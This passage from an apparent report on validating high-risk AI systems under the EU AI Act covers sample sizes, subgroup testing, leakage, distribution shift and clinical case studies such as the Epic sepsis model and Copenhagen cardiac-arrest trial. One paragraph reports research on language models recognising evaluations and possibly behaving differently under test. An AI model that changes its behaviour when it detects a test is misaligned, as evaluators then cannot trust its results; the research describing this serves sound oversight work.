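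The paper explains 95% confidence as meaning that 95% of repeated validations would correctly confirm the method's performance, but the formula only limits the chance that an inadequate system passes. A good system can still fail validation often. One with a true reliability of 99.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. The method therefore suits tasks that a system performs almost perfectly, and it would be useless for showing that emergency-call software catches 85% of cardiac arrests.

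### Testing several groups and reusing test data

If the company tests whether its software works for callers in each of five languages and plans to advertise whichever languages pass, it has the same problem as a company that tries several metrics. If the true sensitivity is exactly 85% in all five, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each language would have a 1% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%, and the company would need about 470 arrests per language instead of 282.

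If the company instead claims that the software works in all five languages and requires every one to pass, one lucky result is no longer enough, so the risk of a false claim stays at 5% or less. But software with a true sensitivity of 90% in every language has an 80% chance of passing each test, and so only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). To raise that chance back to 80%, the company would need about 480 arrests per language, or about 240,000 calls in total if arrests made up 1% of the calls in each language.

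Even a single test leaves much doubt about small groups. In the earlier example, System A caught 12 of 20 arrests reported by non-native speakers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%, so the software might miss nearly two-thirds of these callers' arrests or perform almost as well as it does for everyone else. Before the test, the company should decide which groups matter most and collect enough cases from each.

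Reusing a test set weakens the result in another way. Suppose the software fails on the 282 arrests, the engineers study the calls it missed, and they retest an improved version on the same recordings. A pass would partly reflect fixes for those particular calls. Even if nobody listened to the recordings, each new version would have another chance to pass by luck.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend locking the final test set and never using it to develop the model or choose its architecture. After a failed test, the company should retest on new calls. Each retest needs another 282 arrests, which means another 28,000 calls, so the company should probably set aside several sealed batches at the start. If it plans three attempts, it should also divide the 5% error rate among them, because three fresh tests at 5% each would give inadequate software a 14% chance of passing at least once.

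### How the operating threshold changes errors between groups

One operating threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has measured this in facial recognition software for the police. The AI Act does not cover British police forces, but their software raises the same measurement problem.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC software that compares faces in live video with a watchlist. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, making some 4,000 passes. Mansfield later ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs.

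Lowering the operating threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 raised the share of watchlisted people the software recognised from 79% to 94%. It also raised the number of volunteers with a false match from 0 to 33. Of these, 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60 the software falsely matched six or seven people, depending on other settings, which was too few to reveal a statistically significant difference. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible.

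The National Physical Laboratory has since tested other products on the same volunteers' images. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that police were using at the time to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. The errors of most concern are false matches, which can make someone in the database a suspect, and missed matches. The table shows some of the groups with the largest differences.

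| Operating threshold | False matches, Black women | False matches, White men | Correct matches, Black men | Correct matches, Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 8.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 99.0% |

The false-match columns show how often the software returned a match when the person in the submitted photograph was not in the database. A higher threshold removes the gap in false matches but creates one in correct matches. No threshold in the table removes both gaps, so someone has to decide which error matters more.

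The police made such a decision in 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias, and the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The authorities refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the police setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's results, this rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gap in false matches is large.

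The Home Office replies that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. These checks may prevent many mistakes, but the laboratory tested the algorithm without human review, so its results cannot show how many.

The government has also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and in December 2025 it planned to test it in operation in early 2026. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scoring scale. This is much better than Cognitec's result. But the laboratory identified that range from the same images on which it reports no errors, so the result needs to be confirmed on new images. The sample also included only 60 Black women. By the success-run calculation, finding no false matches among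 60 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 5% of people.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) comes closer to using an acceptance threshold. It cites police guidance that, in most operations, false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people (0.1%) who pass the camera. At an operating threshold of 50, Black women set off false alerts on 2.67% of passes with a watchlist of 180,000 images. The laboratory assumes that this rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist, which gives 0.267% for 18,000 images and 0.027% for 1,800. By that estimate, the software at this setting would meet the guidance for Black women with the 1,800-image list but not with the 18,000-image list.

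At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory considers the software equitable because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people, and the published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them. So few alerts cannot show that the groups have similar false alert rates. The laboratory also made several comparisons without correcting for their number, but a correction would make real differences harder to detect. Because the laboratory treats a non-significant difference as equitable, the software would then pass more easily.

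A stricter test would require evidence that each group's false-alert rate is below the limit. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images, the estimated rate for Black women is 0.083%, just inside the limit of 1 in 1,000, but a rough 95% upper bound is 0.22%, which is above it. Such evidence is easier to obtain when testing against 180,000 images, because the limit becomes 1 in 100. It would then be enough for 299 Black women to each walk past the camera once without a false alert, but the data set contains only 60.

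## How well test data represent the place of use

The last section's calculation, that 282 arrests can show a sensitivity above 85%, assumes that the recorded calls are a random sample of the calls the software will handle. If every recording comes from one centre in Copenhagen, the result holds only for callers, phone lines and dispatchers like those in Copenhagen. Ten thousand more recordings from the same centre would narrow the confidence interval but would not show how well the software detects arrests in Lisbon.

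### What the Act requires of the data

Article 10(3) requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the words "to the best extent possible" qualify only the requirement that the data be complete and free of errors. A company that could not obtain calls from rural centres therefore seems to have no excuse for selling those centres a system tested only on city recordings.

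The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. A provider may meet these standards by combining several data sets, but a pooled result can hide weak performance for one group, as System A's overall sensitivity did for non-native speakers.

Article 10(4) goes further and requires the data to take account of the specific setting in which deployers will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. It names four aspects, which might mean the following for emergency calls:

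- **Geographical:** the languages and accents of the region
- **Contextual:** traffic noise, poor mobile reception or a caller on loudspeaker
- **Behavioural:** the words people use for a collapse, and whether they answer questions or panic
- **Functional:** whether the dispatcher hears the caller first or takes over from another operator

Article 42(1) presumes that a system meets the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where it is meant to be used. The benefit to the provider is modest, because showing that the data reflect the setting is already most of what Article 10(4) requires. An authority that disagreed would presumably have to explain what the data lack.

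The presumption does not extend to Article 10(3), to the tests under Article 9 or to the accuracy requirement in Article 15. Because it concerns the data and not the result, software that detected only 40% of cardiac arrests in a test on entirely local calls would keep the presumption but still fail the accuracy requirement. The wording also assumes that a system has one "specific" setting, which is awkward for a company that sells to forty dispatch centres.

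### Four ways to choose test data

A company can choose its test calls in four main ways, and each can detect different problems.

| Test data | Example | What the test can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The company sets aside a random fifth of its recordings | Overfitting to the training calls | Any peculiarity that all the recordings share |
| Later period | It trains on calls up to 2026 and tests on calls from 2027 | Changes over time, such as a new script for dispatchers | Differences between places |
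| External validation | It tests on calls from centres that supplied no development data | Dependence on the centres in the training data | Peculiarities of centres outside the test |
| Simulation | It adds traffic noise to recordings or hires actors as callers | The effect of one chosen change, even a rare one | Changes that nobody thought of |

Later calls from new centres are a harder test than later calls or new centres alone, but if the software did poorly, the company would not know whether the change in time or place was the cause. A random split is the easiest test to run and the weakest. A company that reports only that result has shown how its software performs on calls from the same centres and period as its training data.

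Simulation lets the company vary one condition and hold the rest constant. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images gradually, found that the loss of accuracy depended on the kind and strength of the change. As images were shifted further towards a cartoon style, the gaps between models widened. Testing at a single level of traffic noise could therefore miss the level at which the software stops working, so the company should test at several.

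However, good results in simulation may not carry over to real conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) points out that models that handle artificially corrupted images well can still do badly on photographs from a different collection. It also cites a case where training on artificially blurred images improved performance on real blurry ones. Software that fails in simulated noise probably has a problem, but it still needs a test on real calls if it passes.

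### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the software benefits during the test from information it would not have in use. The score then overstates performance, often by a lot, and readers cannot detect the error from the score alone.

Duplicates are a common cause of leakage between training and test data. Two bystanders may ring about the same collapse, so both recordings contain the same street noise and details. If the company sends a random 20% of calls to the test set, it will separate such a pair 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the software will then have trained on a near copy of a test call. Splitting the data by incident instead of by call prevents this. Leakage can also happen before the split, for example if engineers search all the recordings, including those they later use for testing, to find the words that best distinguish cardiac arrests.

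Test data can also misrepresent the place of use in a subtler way, when the input contains a consequence of the answer. Recordings of calls in which the dispatcher recognised a cardiac arrest usually include instructions for chest compressions. Software can easily detect the arrest from a phrase such as "push hard in the middle of the chest", but only because the dispatcher has already recognised it. The company should end each test recording at a point when an alert would still be useful.

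Providers that build on another company's language model usually cannot inspect its training data, which may include any test questions that were on the internet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this contamination as a distribution problem, in which a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or form of interaction changes. Unpublished recordings made after the model's training ended are the safest test material.

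### Three kinds of distribution shift

Even without leakage, the calls in use may differ from those in the test. Let *x* be the input, here the sound of a call, and let *y* be the outcome, here whether the patient has a cardiac arrest. *P*(*x*) describes how often each kind of call occurs, *P*(*y*) how common arrests are, and *P*(*y* | *x*) how likely an arrest is given a particular call. Three kinds of shift follow:

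- **Inputs:** *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. More people ring from moving cars, but what they say about a patient means what it did before. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- **Frequency of the outcome:** *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. A district with older residents has more arrests, but each arrest sounds like arrests elsewhere.
- **Relation between input and outcome:** *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. In one region "he's gone" may usually mean that the patient has fainted, and in another that he has died.

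The kinds overlap. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*)/*P*(*x*), so when arrests become more common, the probability of an arrest given the same call also rises. The third kind is useful mainly for describing changes in meaning that a change in frequency does not explain.

A shift in frequency is the easiest to calculate. The last section compared a balanced test set with a centre where 1% of calls are arrests. For any share *p* of arrests, software with the same sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 98% gives this share of correct alerts:

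0.85*p* / (0.85*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

| Arrests among calls | Correct alerts per 100,000 calls | False alerts per 100,000 calls | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 42,500 | 1,000 | 97.7% |
| 2% | 1,700 | 1,960 | 46.4% |
| 1% | 850 | 1,980 | 30.0% |
| 0.5% | 425 | 1,990 | 17.6% |

The software is the same in every row. If a provider advertised that "98% of alerts are correct" based on a balanced test set, seven in ten of the alerts dispatchers received would still be false.

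Scores need the same correction. Suppose the software was trained on equal numbers of calls with and without an arrest, and it gives a call a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Where 1% of calls are arrests, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Anyone who knows the local frequency of arrests can make this adjustment, but it works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place. The hospital data discussed later contradict that assumption.

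### Accidental cues and underspecification

Software may pass a test by relying on something that happens to accompany the right answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in the training images, but it would be absent if doctors used the model to make the initial diagnosis.

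The emergency-call company could create such a cue. If it collects its arrest calls through hospitals and its other calls from a dispatch centre's archive, the two sources may compress sound differently, and the software may learn to recognise the compression. Randomly splitting the calls into training and test sets would not expose the problem, because both sets would contain the cue. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the term "correlation shift" for the resulting failure, in which accidental associations from the training data disappear or reverse.

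D'Amour and colleagues identify a separate problem, which can arise even when a model could perform well without relying on misleading cues. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

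In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the same data, changing only the random seed. All fifty models did about equally well on the standard ImageNet test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

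The same study found a similar pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation was larger than the sample sizes would explain.

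A test result therefore belongs to one trained model. If the company retrains its software on the same recordings with the same settings, it has a new model, and an equal score on the old test does not show that the new one will work as well in a noisy street. The paper describes three kinds of stress test that can reveal such differences:

- **Stratified tests** compare results for separate groups in the same data, such as callers over 70.
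- **Shifted tests** use data that differ in a known way, such as calls over an older phone network.
- **Contrastive tests** change one feature of a single case, for example by compressing the same call in two ways, and check whether the score moves when it should not.

Language models can also respond to signs that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they then behave differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models which say they are in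 a test behave much as they otherwise would, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model that appeared to recognise the evaluation. If the provider of a recruitment system built on such a model tests it on invented CVs in a uniform format, the model might treat men and women alike in the test but not among real applicants. The provider can reduce this risk by testing on real past applications through the interface that employers will use, and by checking how easily the model can tell test cases from live ones.

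### How much performance has fallen

Three well-known studies compared models' performance on standard tests with their performance on new data. Developers have since replaced the models studied, so the figures are out of date, but later work has followed up each study.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new data that should hardly have differed from the original test data. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

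The researchers split the drop into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, if developers had tuned their models to the old test images
- a distribution gap, if the new images differed systematically from the old ones
- a generalisation gap, which is the luck of the sample.

Chance could account for only about one percentage point either way. The newest models lost the least accuracy, even though their developers had had the longest to adapt to the old images, which suggests that tuning was not the main cause. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Accuracy most likely fell because the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

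The models' ranking barely changed, so a company can put some trust in an ordinary test set when choosing between two versions of its software. But an acceptance threshold is an absolute number, and a drop of ten points would take software from 90% to 80%, below the required 85%. These results also do not show that reusing a set of 282 arrests is safe, because the original image sets contained at least 10,000 test images each, which made a lucky score much less likely.

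*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes that the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set has the same class proportions as the original, yet most classifiers lose 6 to 10 points on it. A company that matches the share of arrests in its test data to the share in real calls has therefore dealt with only one kind of shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of newer image models held up well on corrupted images, while that of older models deteriorated. According to *LAION-C* (2025), however, it is underexplored how far models trained on web-scale data can generalise.

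WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, covers larger and more realistic differences. In each of its ten data sets, the test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, users or periods than the training data, or the researchers score each group separately. One data set has about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. The standard model's F1 score, averaged over species, was 47.0 on new photographs from the cameras it had trained on and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. In another data set, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

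A model may score low in a new place because the task is harder there, not because its training data were unsuitable, as Koh and colleagues explain. For example, ears of wheat are harder to count where farmers plant them more densely, so a model would do worse in those fields even if it had trained only on them. The researchers therefore prefer to train a second model on data that include the new place and to test both models there. If the second model does much better, the low score is due to the difference between the first model's training data and the new place. This was the case wherever they had enough data to make the comparison. An emergency-call company that finds low sensitivity in Lisbon could use the same method to learn whether it needs Portuguese recordings or whether the lines there are bad.

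The ten data sets cannot show how common such drops are, because the researchers selected them for their large drops. They left out others in which a real shift did little harm, including object recognition by cars in different locations and the rating of reviews by new users. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models that give a set of possible answers intended to contain the right one with a stated frequency, and these answer sets remained reliable on two of the WILDS data sets. Changes of region remain a problem for wildlife cameras, however. The model in *WildIng* (2026), which was built to cope with such changes, identified only 50% and 40% of animals on two test sets from another region. Using add-on components to fit general models more closely to their training region made them worse elsewhere.

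### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case in medicine is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was developed by Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

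The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 183 of the patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics. About 12% of the alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

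The change of hospital was probably not the main reason for the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. This is the same kind of leakage as picking up a dispatcher's instructions for chest compressions. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after the intervention. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap came from the different definitions and how much from the different patients.

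Performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that areas under the curve in external validations of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

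Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. To compare results across the health systems, they set the operating threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

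| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Operating threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, and its results were close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Better labels and local training seem to have helped, although the study had no untuned version for comparison. But the sites still differed widely. A hospital in Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

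The prevalence formula is also limited because specificity can differ between hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. If specificity had stayed at MetroHealth's 96%, about 39% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct. Only 13% were, because specificity at Michigan was 83%. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were more complex and that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that begins at home.

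The developer advises against using early scores for patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded from these results anyone who developed sepsis in the first hour before a count was available. That removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, which the table does not show. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated, and therefore who counted as having sepsis.

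### One system in many settings

All four health systems had tuned the second sepsis model on their own past patients. If the Act had applied to them and they had also tested the model on local data, each might have had a good claim to the presumption in Article 42(1). Yet the model's specificity was 83% at one system and 96% at another. Testing on data that reflect a setting gives credible results for that setting, but performance can still differ between settings.

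For a company that sells to many dispatch centres, the number of centres in the test matters as well as the number of calls. The success-run formula from the last section can be applied roughly here. If the company picks *k* centres at random from its market and the software passes at every one, it can be 95% confident that the software would pass at more than 0.05^(1/*k*) of all centres. That is only 55% of centres if it tests five, and 74% if it tests ten. To reach 90%, it would need 29 centres, or 8,178 arrests at 282 per centre.

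Even this assumes that the test centres are chosen at random, whereas companies tend to test where they already have partners. Those centres may well have better recordings and more interested staff than other centres, which would make the results too favourable.

Few companies could afford 29 full tests, but a narrower intended purpose would reduce the number of settings the data must represent. Instructions that limit the software to Danish-speaking centres with a particular call-handling procedure would leave fewer differences to test, but would also reduce the number of potential customers. Checks by each buyer after installation could not replace the missing tests, because they would count as monitoring.

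The sepsis thresholds suggest that the company could validate a procedure for setting the operating threshold, rather than one threshold for everybody. At each test centre, it would use some of the calls to choose the threshold and the rest to measure sensitivity and false alerts. A pass would show that the procedure works at centres of that kind. A new customer would then follow the same steps with its own recordings before the first live call.

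## How users and working conditions change performance

A company could test its software on calls from the centre that will use it and still not know how many cardiac arrests the centre will recognise, because that also depends on what dispatchers do with and without an alert.

Suppose dispatchers working alone recognise a share *d* of arrests, and the software flags a share *m* of the ones they miss. Let *a* be the share of those useful alerts on which dispatchers act. Let *s* be the share of all arrests that dispatchers would have recognised alone but dismiss because no alert appears. Dispatchers and software together then recognise:

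*d* + (1 − *d*)*ma* − *s*

A test on recordings can estimate *m* if the company knows which arrests the dispatchers missed. Only a test with dispatchers can estimate *a* and *s*, and these can change which product is better. In the earlier comparison, dispatchers alone recognised 75 of 100 arrests. System A flagged 13 of the 25 they missed and raised no alert on 3 of the 75 they recognised. System B flagged 20 of the 25 and raised no alert on 25 of the 75.

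| How dispatchers behave | Arrests recognised with System A | Arrests recognised with System B |
|---|---|---|
| They act on every alert and ignore silence | 88 | 95 |
| They act on half of the useful alerts and ignore silence | 81.5 | 85 |
| They act on half, and silence makes them drop one in five correct suspicions | 80.9 | 80 |

System B loses its lead in the bottom row because it is silent on so many arrests that dispatchers would have recognised by themselves.

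### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested software from the Danish company Corti that is much like the example, first on recordings and then on live calls. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the software on 108,607 calls from 2014 and used a national registry to identify the 918 that were cardiac arrests.

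The software flagged 117 arrests that dispatchers had missed, and missed 10 that they had recognised. If dispatchers had acted on every correct alert, they would have recognised 85% of the arrests instead of 72%. The software's median time to recognition was 44 seconds, against 54 for dispatchers. However, it produced its yes-or-no result at the end of each recording, when it had also processed the dispatcher's questions and instructions. The researchers acknowledged that a result at the end of a call is less useful than one during it, and called for a randomised trial.

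Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran that trial with the same model between September 2018 and December 2019. When the software flagged a possible arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. This happened on 5,242 calls, most of them false alarms, and 654 confirmed arrests remained for the main analysis.

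Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. In both groups, dispatchers took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest. They started giving instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with alerts and 62% without.

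Distribution shift does not explain this result, because the software did as well on live calls as on the recordings:

| | Software, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 recordings | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alerts or suspicions that were correct | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

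Part of the explanation is statistical. The trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 points. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect a gain of 10 points. Detecting the observed gain of 2.6 points with 80% power would have required about 1,750 arrests in each group, or seven years at the trial's pace. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved their work on calls without them.

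How dispatchers responded to the alerts explains the rest. They missed 22 arrests even with an alert on the screen. At the rate of the group whose alerts were hidden, they would have missed about 30. The alerts may therefore have helped them recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, but the numbers are small enough that the alerts may have made no difference. The alerts also saved little time. Dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

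It is less certain why dispatchers passed over correct alerts. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), who included two of the trial's researchers, examined the system in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* and suggested several reasons. One is alert fatigue, in which people stop attending to warnings because so many are false. Distrust seems more likely than fatigue, however, because each dispatcher saw few false alerts. More than four in five alerts were false, but the centre's roughly 65 dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts in 16 months, or about two each per month.

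*To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) also points to distrust. The software did not show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or give a confidence level, so dispatchers could not easily judge whether to believe the alert. Training may have mattered too. The lead researcher introduced the software in hour-long sessions at four staff meetings before a one-month pilot. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more education.

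Published accounts also differ on what dispatchers had to do after an alert. According to the trial report, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once. Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking again would catch some false alarms but use up part of the 20 seconds.

Forcing dispatchers to obey every alert would have led them to recognise 54 more arrests across both groups and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Obeying every alert is therefore worthwhile only if *U* from the earlier comparison of errors, the number of false alerts that are as bad as one missed arrest, is above 28. Better training might achieve as much without the extra ambulances. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association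 performance goals* cites work by Hardeland and colleagues in which recognition rose from 89% to 95% alongside education, simulations and feedback.

The Copenhagen service put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial results appeared in January 2021.

### Poor inputs and interruptions

Working conditions can also reduce the software's performance. During the trial it processed only 75% of the centre's calls because its servers could not handle the load. The sensitivity of 85% applies only to those calls. If the calls it missed had included a quarter of all arrests, it would have flagged only 64% of arrests (0.75 × 0.85). A company that tests on stored recordings will not discover this problem, because the software can process recordings whenever a server is free.

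The caller is another source of poor input. Someone in cardiac arrest can't describe it, so the information comes from a relative or passer-by who may be frightened or in another room. In the 2014 recordings, the software recognised 87% of arrests when the caller was beside the patient and 43% when the caller could not reach the patient. Dispatchers did worse in both situations, at 78% and 25%. Some patients gasp after collapsing, and a caller may mistakenly report this as normal breathing.

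Language, by contrast, could give dispatchers an advantage over the software. Corti had trained the software on Danish calls, while some dispatchers also understood English or German. Zicari and colleagues learned in their workshops that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a strong dialect. In those calls, a dispatcher who was reassured by the lack of an alert would have been relying on software that was less accurate than they were.

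Google's early work in Thailand is a well-known case from outside emergency medicine. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used software to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that social and environmental factors in the clinics affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. Beede argued in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* that developers should evaluate systems this way, with clinicians and patients, before deploying them widely.

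A larger study followed the software through Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Regional specialists checked every image, so the study shows how well the software read images in working clinics, but not how patients would have fared without the check. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist. Some had to make the journey only because their photographs were too poor for the software to grade.

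### Breast screening, where use confirmed a benefit

The strongest evidence that people can do better with AI than without it comes from breast screening. In standard European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the system decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images and marked suspicious areas for them.

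*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% increase, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

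Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the same figures as 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase. It gives better evidence that AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44% and raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% with no loss of specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Because it can rise when screening finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms, it is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a fall in interval cancers would be. However, sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, which matter most.

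The German PRAIM study was larger but observational. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group.

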